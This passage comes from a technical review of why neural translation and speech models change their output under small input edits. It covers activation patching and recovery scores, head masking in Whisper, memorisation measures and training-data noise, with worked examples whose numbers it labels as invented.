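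Suppose the lead is +1.2 in the original run, −0.4 in the edited run and +0.8 after the patch. The recovery is then $(0.8+0.4)/(1.2+0.4)=0.75$. A patch with no effect has a recovery of 0, and one that restores the whole lead has a recovery of 1. Recovery is below 0 if the patch moves the lead further from its original value, and above 1 if the patch moves it past that value.

The architecture fixes some results in advance. At the input layer, only the adverb's vector differs between the runs, so copying it gives a recovery of exactly 1 and copying any other word's vector gives 0. Copying the decoder's last state at "am" also gives 1. So does copying all the encoder's final states at once, because the decoder gets no other information about the German sentence. If the software fails these checks, it contains an error. The patches in between are the informative ones, and they might look like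 this (invented numbers):

| Encoder layer | Adverb | "erleichtert" | "bescheiden" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Here the adverb's effect moves into the state of "erleichtert" mostly between layers 2 and 4, so the next step is to patch single attention heads at "erleichtert" in layers 3 and 4. The values in a row don't have to add up to 1, because later layers combine the states nonlinearly.

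*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied a small Transformer trained on brackets. Recovery at the closing bracket jumped from 0 to 1 at a single attention layer. Removing the directions that probes had used to read the nesting depth or the distance between brackets did not ruin accuracy, but cutting the attention link to the relevant open bracket did. Interventions can therefore distinguish information the model uses from information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use.

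To measure how much a shift in attention weights mattered, one can also patch the weights and the value vectors separately and compare their recoveries. Suppose the original weights move the lead from −0.4 to only −0.3, while the original vectors move it to +0.9. The recoveries are then 0.06 and 0.81, so even a striking shift in weights contributed very little.

Recovery and a count of restored words measure different things, because the recovery needed to restore a word depends on the leads in the two runs. With leads of +1.2 and −0.4, any recovery above 0.25 brings back "relieved", but with leads of +0.1 and −4.0, it would take more than 0.97. In a near-tie, even a high recovery can be meaningless. If the leads are +0.08 and −0.07, a patch that shifts the lead by 0.1 has a recovery of 0.67, but almost any disturbance could cause a shift that small.

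### Patching in both directions, and inputs of different lengths

One should also run the reverse patch, which puts a vector from the edited run into the original run and measures how much of the lead disappears, because the two directions test different things. Suppose two encoder states both carry the sense "relieved" and either is enough for the decoder. Restoring one in the edited run then brings the word back, but spoiling one in the original run changes nothing. If the decoder needs both, restoring one has no effect, while spoiling one loses the word. The two directions agree only if the states' contributions add up. In Akarlar's experiments, spoiling a correct answer was easier than repairing a false one. That would fit a model that needs several intact states at once, although the results were noisy.

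If the edit deletes a word, the shorter run has no position to copy that word's state into, and the words after it shift position, which affects their states. Cross-attention outputs and decoder states avoid this problem because, with a shared prefix, each run has exactly one such vector at "am" in a given decoder layer, however long the German sentence is. So for the original "sehr" pair, where the edit deletes the adverb, it is safest to start with the decoder and treat the encoder patches with more caution.

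### Patches from unrelated sentences

A patch can bring back "relieved" because it disturbs the edited run, or because it carries something common to all well-translated sentences. To check for this, one can patch in a state from an unrelated sentence at the same layer and a comparable position. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) ran this check on a language model solving 32 word problems. States from another randomly chosen problem still moved the output in the desired direction, though less than states from the same problem. Random vectors did not reproduce the improvement.

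Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, give an example in which a patch without this control would have been badly misleading. They looked for sentences that Gemma 3, a decoder-only model with 4 billion parameters, translated well in one language direction and poorly in another. They copied the state of the last prompt token from the good run into the poor one. This token is a fixed part of the prompt, so it has the same role in both runs. They scored the results with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation.

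In pairs whose good direction led into English, patching layer 15 raised the score against the English reference by 8.0 points, and patching layer 16 raised it by 28.5. Patching in states from unrelated sentences raised the score by 7.8 and 28.5 points. Those states supplied the output language but nothing about the content, so the larger gain at layer 16 is not evidence that the sentence's meaning arrives there.

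The content of the patched state began to matter one layer later, at layer 17. In pairs with the same target language, patching in the matching state there raised the score by 1.8 points, while patching in an unrelated state lowered it by 2.4. On four-way reading questions, accuracy was 71% with the matching state and 26% with an unrelated one, about what guessing would give.

The "sehr" pair should have at least two such controls. One uses the state of "erleichtert" from another sentence where the model translates it as "relieved". If that state works as well as the original, the patch probably supplies the word sense. The other uses the state of a different adjective, which should not bring back "relieved" at all.

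### Removing attention from a translation decoder

An older experiment on translation removed modules instead of swapping states. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, trained a six-layer English–German Transformer and translated TED talks, which were unlike its training text. They counted 652 of 7,883 outputs as hallucinations because these shared almost no words with the reference. Then they gave the decoder the correct translation as its prefix and read the next word directly from each layer's state, with and without that layer's attention modules. The table shows how often this word was correct in the last two layers, with the relative gap worked out from their figures:

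| Decoder layer | Module removed | All sentences | Hallucinated sentences | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 59.0% | 47.7% | 19% |
| 5 | Self-attention | 35.8% | 24.2% | 32% |
| 5 | Cross-attention | 23.3% | 21.5% | 8% |
| 6 | None | 68.0% | 55.3% | 19% |
| 6 | Self-attention | 23.4% | 17.0% | 27% |
| 6 | Cross-attention | 5.4% | 4.6% | 15% |

Without cross-attention, the absolute gap in layer 6 shrinks from 12.7 points to 0.8, so Yan and colleagues conclude that hallucination affects cross-attention most. But accuracy without cross-attention is only 5.4%, so a gap of 12.7 points is no longer possible. Relative to overall accuracy, the gap in layer 6 falls only from 19% to 15%. Layer 5 supports their conclusion better.

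The hallucinated sentences were also harder from the start. Yan and colleagues could predict 39.0% of the translated words from the source words' input vectors across all sentences, but only 28.6% in the hallucinated ones. Some of these may not be hallucinations, since a correct output can share few words with a very free human translation. Yan and colleagues deliberately left out perturbed inputs, so the study can't show what a small edit does to cross-attention.

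### Patching and masking in Whisper

Since 2025, researchers have applied these methods to Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder model for speech recognition. Whisper large-v3 has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers, with 20 heads in each of the decoder's attention blocks.

Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase hundreds of times. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, collected 102 recordings prone to this. They patched decoder blocks, replacing their outputs with those from clean recordings that caused no repetition. Patching cross-attention in layer 23 resolved 76% of the cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13%. Patching self-attention or feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect. One of the 640 cross-attention heads, in layer 18, suppressed repetition by 78.1% on its own.

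The layer and the head together covered only 89% of the cases, although Glazer and colleagues describe the failure as highly localised. If all these percentages count the same recordings, each patch would have worked on its own in at least 65% of them, so patching in more than one place can stop the repetition. The donor was also a different recording, not the other half of a minimal pair, so a patch that ends the repetition might still produce the wrong words.

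Another of their experiments is closer to a volatile pair, because only one word is at stake. They generated 700 spoken sentences containing an unlikely word where a similar-sounding one would fit better, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the more plausible word in 153 of them. Glazer and colleagues then blended the vector $a$ of one component at a time with its counterpart from a recording of white noise:

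$$\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}$$

Of 136 cases, patches in the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 and patches in the decoder in 126, so both worked in about 120. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder favours words that fit the context and can override the sound. If translation encoders behave similarly, a word's sense could go wrong before it reaches the decoder, as in the invented table for "erleichtert". However, when "lice" and "rice" are nearly tied, a search through dozens of components gives the result many chances to flip. One would need to know how often the same noise turns a correct word into a wrong one.

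Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, switched heads off instead of patching them. They ran Whisper on 8,732 short clips of city sounds without speech. It wrote text for 99.97% of them, most often just "so". They then masked the decoder's self-attention heads, which they number from 0 to 19, and measured the word error rate on real speech as well:

| Heads masked | Clips with invented text | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
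|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

The effects of masking individual heads aren't additive. Masking head 0, 1, 6 or 11 alone reduced the invented text, but masking 1 and 11 together worked less well than masking 1 alone. Adding head 0 to the best set of masked heads made all three figures worse.

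Wang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the hallucinations to three heads. They later retrained these heads in every decoder layer, which suggests that each head number refers to 32 heads, one per layer, or 96 in total. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so the grouping is arbitrary. Searching layer by layer might find a smaller set that does less damage to speech recognition.

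Changes to the encoder can suppress invented text too. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, altered the encoder's states along learned directions and reduced large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.88% to 27.33% on their own set of recordings without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) instead removes such directions from the decoder's states. If changes at several points in a network can suppress a failure, success at one point doesn't prove that the failure started there.

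### Arithmetic answers that patching did not restore

For edits that leave the meaning unchanged, the most direct patching evidence comes from decoder-only models. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, a preprint from April 2026, took 677 school arithmetic problems. They changed the characters' names in 341 of them and the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". A flip is a problem that the model solves in the original wording and gets wrong in the new one. For 60 flips per model, they copied the original run's states into the edited run at the token positions that differed, one layer at a time:

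| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, new names | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, new number format | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Restored by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Restored by removing one feed-forward block | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Best repair of the model | 5.2% | 12.2% | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues conclude that the failures are localised in Llama and spread across many layers in the other two models. A simpler possibility is that the paired inputs did not line up token by token. If they did, copying every input vector that differs would turn the edited problem back into the original one, and the model would have to give its original answer, whatever its architecture. Even if the patches started after the first layer, the edit would have had little chance to spread, so a recovery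 of 0 in 60 is hard to explain for aligned pairs.

The pairs may well not have been aligned. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" reverses the order of number and unit, and an edit that adds a token shifts every later token by one position. Copying states by position would then put one word's state in another word's place. Models also split text differently, so the same pair could line up in Llama but not in Qwen. The patch may also not have stayed active while the model wrote its solution.

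Deleting a single feed-forward block restored 29 of Qwen's 60 answers, and deleting a single attention block restored 24, which makes it even stranger that copying in the correct states restored none. Perhaps many of these answers were so unstable that at least one of the 28 deletions was likely to flip them back. We can't tell without knowing how often the same deletions spoil correct answers. Repeating the test only on pairs with matching tokens, and confirming that patching the input vectors gives a recovery of 1, would help show whether the cause is spread out or the patch is faulty.

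Han and colleagues also propose a cascading amplification index. They use the logit lens to turn each layer's state into word probabilities and measure the divergence $\Delta_l$ between the two runs at layer $l$. With $L$ for the last layer and $l_0$ for the first layer at which the top words differ, the index is

$$\text{CAI}=\frac{1}{L-l_0}\sum_{l=l_0}^{L-1}\big[\Delta_{l+1}>\Delta_l\big]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the divergence grows and 0 if it doesn't. Divergences of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40 grow in three of four steps, which gives an index of 0.75. The size of each step makes no difference. The index separated flips from stable pairs only weakly. Its AUC was 0.679 for Mistral, 0.593 for Llama and 0.560 for Qwen, where guessing would give 0.5. For Qwen, simply noting the first layer at which the runs diverged worked better (0.605).

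Han and colleagues' attempts at repair restored at most 12.2% of the flipped answers (27 of 222, for Llama). They take Llama's higher rate as support for their classification, but its lead over Qwen (14 of 195) is only about 1.7 standard errors, and three models are too few to test a classification with three classes. Even Llama's rate is far below the 72% that patching restored, which isn't surprising, because a patch uses the correct states for each problem, while a repair has to work for all of them at once.

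### Heads that carry the task or the language

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why a language model can do a task with one prompt but fail with another. Their paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compares instructions ("The capital city of Japan is") with examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They tested 17 simple tasks in 13 decoder-only models, with the main results from Llama-3.1-8B.

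Projecting the output of each attention head onto the vocabulary identified heads whose top words described the task. For both capital-city prompts, for instance, one head in layer 16 produced "cities" and "towns". On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts.

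In prompts that led to wrong answers, fewer of these heads were active, and their outputs were shorter vectors. Yang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs in failing prompts with the scaled-up average from successful prompts, which repaired some of the failures. Strengthening the heads too much breaks the output, though. As they strengthened the heads for the Python programming language, the model switched from JavaScript to Python and eventually just repeated the word "Python".

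An instruction and a list of examples differ far more than the members of a minimal pair, so the 73% doesn't measure how much two nearly identical inputs share. Another of their comparisons is closer to a minimal pair. Examples that pair products with their makers become ambiguous if one of them is "Hwasong-6: North Korea", because the second item can also be read as a country. With such an example in the prompt, the heads for the intended task became weaker and those for the competing task became stronger. Something similar might happen between the two senses of "erleichtert", but this would need to be tested in a translation encoder.

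Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the heads that let decoder-only models translate. They gave the models five example translations, then corrupted the examples by using either translations in various wrong languages or unrelated sentences in the right language. For each head, they replaced its output on the corrupted prompt with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the correct next token.

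A translation has many tokens, so they had to choose where to measure this. They forced the correct translation as the prefix under both the intact prompt $c$ and the corrupted prompt $\tilde c$, and chose the position where the predictions differed most:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid c,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid\tilde c,y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the translation up to position $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The choice of position often made little difference, although smaller models were more sensitive to it. Measuring at the first token identified much the same top heads.

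For a minimal pair, this rule could select the wrong position. If the probability of an edited number falls from 0.99 to 0.01, as it should, the divergence there is about 4.5, counting only two candidates. For the near-tie between "relieved" and "easier", with leads of +0.08 and −0.07, the divergence is about 0.003, so the rule would always select the number. One has to either exclude the expected change before applying the rule or patch at the first divergence step.

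Fewer than 1% of the heads stood out, and the heads for the target language were mostly different from those for the meaning. Switching off 1% of the language heads made the model mix several languages when it translated out of English, while switching off random heads did not have this effect. But the language heads probably wouldn't explain "relieved" and "easier", because both runs translate into English. As *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out, the altered prompt in a patching experiment essentially defines the task under study. Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two inputs.

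### How the set-up changes the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the method of altering the input affects the findings. In sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either replaced the landmark with another of the same token length or added strong random noise to its input vectors. Earlier work with noise had located factual recall in the early and middle feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda also found a peak in the same layers when they used noise, but it was two to five times as high as with replaced words, where it hardly stood out. They suspect that noise produces vectors unlike any the model normally processes and so disrupts its usual mechanisms. A minimal pair avoids this problem because both sentences are ordinary.

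Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring a patch's effect by the difference between two logits rather than the probability of one word, partly because probability can miss components that work against the correct answer. Equal changes in the logit difference can also change the probability by very different amounts. If only two words compete, a patch that raises the logit difference in favor of "relieved" by 3 raises the word's probability from 0.2% to 4.7% when the difference starts at −6, but from 27% to 88% when it starts at −1.

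Patching one component at a time can miss parts of a known mechanism. In GPT-2 small, three heads copy the right name when the model completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Zhang and Nanda patched single heads and measured the effect by logit difference, but they detected only one of the three, whichever way they altered the input.

Such misses can occur when other heads compensate. Suppose head A adds 1.0 to the lead of "relieved", while head B adds nothing while A is active but 0.8 when A is removed. Removing A then lowers the lead by only 0.2, so A looks unimportant, but removing both lowers it by 1.0. Patching likely groups of heads together would reveal this, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. Even the 48 cross-attention heads of a six-layer translation model form 1,128 pairs and 17,296 groups of three.

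### From a location to a description

A recovery of 0.85 at "erleichtert" would show where the two runs differ, but not which property of the state had changed or how an adverb had changed it. Copying only the part of the difference that lies along the gradient of the lead would narrow this down.

A stricter test is to build the state from a description instead of copying it. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, did this for small recurrent encoder-decoders that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. Their hypothesis was that the encoder's final state is a sum of terms, each binding a token to its position. If $f_i$ is a vector for the token at position $i$ and $r_i$ a vector for the position itself, the state is

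$$h=W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{6} f_i\, r_i^{\top}\Big)+b$$

where vec writes the matrix as one long vector, and $W$ and $b$ are a learned matrix and a constant vector. They fitted this formula to the encoder's states and then gave the decoder the constructed states in place of the real ones. Averaged over the networks and tasks, the decoder still produced the correct sequence 99.97% of the time.

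That result supports a claim about what information the state contains and how it is encoded. It was possible because the networks were tiny, had no attention, and solved tasks whose relevant information was known in advance. For "erleichtert", we would first need a comparable account of how the encoder represents the two senses and how a neighbouring adverb changes the balance between them.

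## Tracing volatility to the training data

Suppose patching has traced the switch from "relieved" to "easier" to one attention head, which carries information from "sehr" into the state of "erleichtert". This explains how the trained network turns the edit into a different word, but not why the head responds to an adverb that has no bearing on the choice. The head learned this response in training, so something in the training data must have reinforced it. The same architecture trained on other text might treat both sentences alike.

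There are two main ideas about how the training data could cause this volatility. One is that the model has memorised particular sentences and fails on inputs close to them. The other is that it has learned to translate words by the contexts it saw them in, instead of by rules that hold in any context. Both could be true of the same model, but they predict failures on different inputs.

### Memorised sentences under perturbation

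Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, measured memorisation by leaving training examples out. They took 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from TED talks and trained ten six-layer Transformers, each on a different random subset of about 101,000 pairs. The memorisation value of example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\overline{M}_{\text{with } i}-\overline{M}_{\text{without } i}$$

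where $\overline{M}$ is the average score of the models' translations of that sentence against its training translation. If models that saw the pair score 0.9 and the others 0.2, the value is 0.7. On average, fewer than four of the ten models lacked any given pair, so single values are rough.

Raunak and colleagues then compared the 100 most memorised examples with 100 random ones from the rest. They put each of 30 common tokens at the beginning of every sentence and counted a hallucination if the new translation shared almost nothing with the old one. They repeated this for three ways of scoring translations:

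| Score behind the memorisation value | Memorised sentences that hallucinated | Random sentences that hallucinated | All hallucinations, memorised | All hallucinations, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (character overlap) | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 30 | 5 |

The contrast is far too large to be chance with chrF but small with exact match, probably because exact match misses sentences that a model has memorised almost word for word. Even in the top row, only 431 of the 3,000 possible insertions, about 14%, caused hallucinations.

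Raunak and colleagues connect the result to Feldman's (2020) theory of the long tail. Language contains many rare kinds of sentence, and a model can do well on a rare kind only by memorising the few examples in its training data. Because few other sentences in the data resemble such an example, the model has little from which to learn what stays the same when a word is added.

But the memorised sentences were also odd. One was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" ("gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble"), and another alternated between "beweg dich!" ("move!") and "nein!" ("no!"). Sentences like these might be fragile even in a model that had not memorised them.

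Later work by Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), *Memorisation Cartography*, helps to separate the two possibilities. They trained 40 Transformers for each of five language pairs, each on a random half of a corpus of one million sentence pairs. They computed memorisation from the probability of the training translation instead of a text score. Values from one group of 20 models correlated at 0.94 with values from the other 20, so this measure is much less noisy. When they provoked hallucinations in English–Dutch models, the affected sentences tended to have higher memorisation values, but only in models that had trained on those sentences. This suggests that oddness alone did not make the sentences fragile, because the link should then have appeared in the other models too.

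Memorisation was strongest for sentences whose translations contain rare words (a rank correlation of −0.46 with the frequency of the rarest word). It was also stronger when words were split into more subwords (0.40 for the source) and when sentences were longer (0.26). The models rarely memorised badly mismatched pairs, even after 100 passes through the data.

### Noise in the training corpus

A mismatched pair is easier to learn if part of it keeps coming back. Raunak and colleagues tested this by adding 21,000 false pairs to the TED data, about 12% of the total. They varied whether the German side, the English side or both repeated, then translated 21 German sentences. The counts below follow from their percentages, and a dash means that they gave no figure:

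| False pairs added | Hallucinations of any kind | Repetitive hallucinations | Copies of a training translation | BLEU, ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.65 |
| New source, new translation each time | 7 | 0 | 0 | 33.75 |
| New sources, 21 recurring translations | 9 | 1 | 8 | 33.26 |
| 21 recurring sources, new translations | – | 16 | 0 | 34.03 |
| 21 fixed pairs, 1,000 copies of each | – | – | – | 33.89 |

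One test sentence means "that is an unpleasant situation that we want to avoid in future". The model trained with recurring translations produced "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this", which is fluent but detached from the source. The model trained with recurring sources produced "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeated part of the phrase with "the world" as its subject. Its training data paired each of the 21 sources with a thousand different translations, so it could learn little from them beyond common phrases. The model trained with fixed pairs reproduced the false translations.

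These models had the same architecture and training settings, so the added pairs determined how they failed. The attention map for the football sentence had the pattern that researchers associate with hallucinations. Someone who looked only at attention would have seen this symptom but might have missed its cause, a set of false pairs. BLEU hardly changed, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem.

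The results are less clear for English to German, where recurring sources led to 10 repetitive outputs and recurring translations to only 2 copies. The set-up was also extreme, because the 21 test sentences were themselves the recurring sources and all the false pairs came from WMT data, not TED talks. A model could therefore have learned to associate this style of text with false translations. Raunak and colleagues did not edit the test sentences, so the experiment explains kinds of hallucination but not why a small edit triggers one.

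### When the beginning of a sentence is enough

Training dozens of models takes a lot of compute. *Finding Memo* (Raunak and Menezes, 2022) proposed a test that needs only one. It counts an example as memorised if the model produces the exact training translation from no more than the first three quarters of the source. In a large English–German Transformer trained on 48.2 million pairs, 520 of 208,242 examples met this condition, or 0.25%. The rate was 0.17% for examples that occurred once in the training data and 0.32% for those that occurred twice.

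They then replaced one word at a time with another that fitted the context, which makes this the closest of these experiments to a minimal pair. In one training example, "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" has the translation "Warum in Peru studieren?", which leaves out the courses. The model behaved as follows:

| English input | German output |
|---|---|
| Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses | Warum in Peru studieren? |
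| Why study in Peru? University Courses | Warum in Peru studieren? |
| You study in Peru? Spanish Courses | Sie studieren in Peru? Spanischkurse |

Changing "Spanish" to "University" had no effect on the translation, because the model was reproducing one it had memorised. Changing "Why" to "You" changed the first word of the translation, as it should, but also made the missing courses appear. This extra change counts as volatility even though it improved the translation.

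Across all 520 examples, the output stayed identical after 52% of the edits in the last part of the sentence, 17% of those in the earlier part and 8% of those to the first word. Every substitution changes the source, so a good model should usually change its translation too. The 52% rate therefore shows a failure to respond to the edit, while the 8% rate is closer to normal behaviour. Memorisation thus makes a model too stable on one side of a boundary, and its output jumps when an edit crosses that boundary.

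When Raunak and Menezes added an exclamation mark to the start of each input sentence, the translation changed for 339 of the 520 examples. The average estimated quality of those 339 translations rose from 55 to 84 on the COMET-QE scale. They had tried five symbols and reported the best. The model could evidently translate many of these sentences properly but did not do so when the input began exactly as in training.

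### Translating words by their usual contexts

"Ich bin erleichtert und bescheiden" is an ordinary sentence made of common words, so memorisation is not an obvious explanation for it. Fadaee and Monz suspect that volatility is a side effect of models not being compositional. A compositional model that handles "John loves Mary" correctly should also handle "Mary loves John" correctly. Their explanation is untested, but it is more general than memorisation and could cover the German sentence.

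Fadaee goes further in the closing chapter of her thesis, where she concludes that the models "often rely on memorized patterns to translate new sentences". She draws on Lake and Baroni (2018), who trained networks to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. The networks failed when the test commands differed systematically from the training ones. But Fadaee relies on the same volatility experiments and doesn't test composition separately, so her conclusion is stronger than the data allow. A strictly compositional model would be stable, so instability shows that a model isn't strictly compositional, but it doesn't show what the model does instead. The model could apply a general rule for combining words that gives neighbouring words slightly too much influence.

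An example from Rios and colleagues (2018), which Fadaee quotes in her introduction, shows what dependence on familiar contexts could look like. A German sentence compares "Hedge-Fund-Anlagen" (hedge fund assets) with "traditionelle Anlagen" (traditional assets). The model translated "Anlagen" as "assets" the first time and "plants" the second. The German word can mean either, and only the words right next to it had changed.

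### Idioms as a test of composition

Idioms test whether a model translates too literally, because a translator should not build an idiom's meaning from its separate words. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) studied six-layer encoder-decoders that translate English into seven European languages. They used 37,000 sentences containing expressions such as "at sea", some figurative and some literal. An automatic rule classed a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's key words, and as a paraphrase otherwise. The models translated 76–82% of the figurative uses word for word, depending on the language.

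To find out what happens when a model does recognise an idiom, Dankers and colleagues compared paraphrased figurative uses with literal uses translated word for word:

- In the encoder, the words of a figurative idiom gave more attention to one another and less to the surrounding sentence.
- In cross-attention, the decoder gave less weight to the idiom's noun and more to the end-of-sentence token.
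- The hidden states of the idiom's nouns changed more from layer to layer.
- When the researchers blocked attention to a noun outside the idiom, the states of a figurative idiom changed less than those of a literal one.

The encoder seems to group a recognised idiom into a unit, and the decoder then writes the paraphrase, relying less on the individual source words. To test this causally, Dankers and colleagues removed from the encoder's states the information that linear classifiers could use to predict a paraphrase. On average, 27–40% of an idiom's paraphrases then became word-for-word translations. But removing information about whether the idiom's words are common or rare had almost as large an effect (27–34%), and the two rates were identical for German and Swedish. The experiment is therefore better evidence that paraphrases are fragile than that the removed information was specifically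 about figurative meaning.

In the English–Dutch training corpus, 54% of the human translations found for these idioms were paraphrases. On those sentences, the model still translated the idiom word for word 51% of the time. A lack of paraphrases in the training data therefore can't explain these errors.

Fadaee and Monz attributed volatility to too little composition, but these models compose too much. Both can be true if a model translates word by word by default and learns exceptions that only some inputs trigger. An edit could then switch an exception on or off. The earlier English–Dutch results of Dankers and colleagues fit this explanation, since those models translated an idiom as a whole only in some contexts. For well-recognised idioms, though, the surrounding words have less influence, which suggests that the trigger lies mostly in the idiom itself.

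### Testing the accounts on a minimal pair

For a volatile pair, the two accounts predict different things:

| | A memorised sentence | A learned dependence on context |
|---|---|---|
| Where else the model fails | On other edits of the same sentence | On the same word in other sentences with similar neighbours |
| What one of the outputs looks like | A particular training translation, or part of one | The other common reading of the word |
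| Effect of removing a few training sentences | The failure disappears | Almost none |

The easiest check is to search the training corpus for sentences that share a long stretch with either input in the pair, and for translations that match either output. Searching only for exact whole sentences isn't enough, because the model could have memorised a fragment or a near-duplicate.

For the context account, one counts how the training data translate the word with and without the edited neighbour. Suppose that "erleichtert" without "sehr" in front of it corresponds to "relieved" 700 times and "easier" 800 times, while "sehr erleichtert" corresponds to "relieved" 100 times and "easier" 400 times (invented numbers). If the model followed these counts, inserting "sehr" there would move the lead of "relieved" by

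$$\ln\frac{100}{400}-\ln\frac{700}{800}\approx-1.25$$

which one can compare with the shift in the logits. Such counts are plausible, because "sehr erleichtert" can also mean "made much easier", as in "das hat die Arbeit sehr erleichtert" ("that made the work much easier"). This might explain the output "very much easier". It wouldn't explain why "sehr" before "bescheiden" led to "relieved", which needs a separate count.

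Influence estimates search for responsible examples without a guess about what they look like. Let $D$ be the difference between the leads of "relieved" in the two runs. Removing training example $z$ from a set of $n$ examples would change $D$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta D^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $\theta$ contains the model's weights, $L(z)$ is the loss on $z$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. An example scores highly if learning it pushed the weights in a direction that affects the two runs differently. For a model with 60 million weights, $H$ has $3.6\times10^{15}$ entries, so one has to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum and that the removal changes the weights only slightly, so its results are best used as a list of suspects.

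Retraining without the suspected sentences is the most direct test of whether they cause the volatility. A single retrained model is weak evidence, because a different random starting point could also change the output when two options are nearly tied. The test needs several models trained with the suspected sentences, several trained without them, and several trained without an equal number of randomly chosen sentences. Removing near-duplicates together also helps, since the model could learn the same thing from any copies that remain.

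A collection of models like the one in *Memorisation Cartography* makes part of this possible without new training, because any given sentence is missing from the training data of about half its 40 models. If $D$ varies between models with a standard deviation of 1, the difference in mean $D$ between two groups of 20 has a standard error of about 0.32, so effects below roughly 0.6 would be hard to detect. Testing all million sentences at the usual 5% level would also flag about 50,000 by chance, so the sentences to test should come from the corpus search or the influence estimates.

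Removing memorised sentences can also cause new failures. When Dankers and colleagues retrained English–Dutch models without selected groups of examples, removing the more strongly memorised ones generally reduced translation quality and resistance to hallucination the most. A retrained model that gets the "sehr" pair right could therefore be more volatile elsewhere, so the control pairs are worth rerunning too.

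### Evidence since 2025

Recent findings differ on how edits to a text affect language models' memorisation of it. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) contrasts Stoehr and colleagues (2024), who found that memorisation survived significant changes to a text, with Xie and colleagues (2025), who found that slight changes could break it on particular tasks.

The role of frequency isn't settled either. *Memory Dial* (2026) varied how strongly training encouraged language models to memorise, and reports that they memorised frequent sequences more readily than rare ones. Its figures are less clear, since under strong encouragement the middle-frequency group had a lower loss (26.58) than the most frequent group (27.21), and a lower loss means better memorised. In translation, rare words were associated with more memorisation, but that was measured by the leave-out value. Loss measures how well the model predicts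 a sequence, while the leave-out value measures how much it needs that particular example to do so.

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) studied a common way of building small encoder-decoder translation models. A large teacher model translates the source side of the corpus, and a smaller student trains on those translations instead of the human ones. The students' rate of memorisation was 57% higher than that of same-size models trained on the original data, as measured by the test that cuts off the end of the source. Repetitive hallucinations rose by 31% on average, though the change varied widely and one of the five language pairs had no increase. They shortened the sources instead of changing single words, so the results don't show whether distilled models are also more volatile under small edits.

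For a distilled model, a search of the original corpus can miss the responsible sentence, so one has to search the teacher's translations as well. Of the examples that the students had memorised, 59% matched translations that the teacher had written. One student, given only the fragment "Electrical industry in Dominican", added the web address "AmarillasLatinas.net" to its German translation, although that address was in the missing part of the source.

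## Using the findings to change the model

Researchers can make a model less volatile by removing suspect sentences from its training data. They can also change how it splits words, its training objective, how it selects the final text, or a few of its attention heads. The diagnosis helps them choose among these remedies, although they found several just by looking at outputs.

### Varying the segmentation

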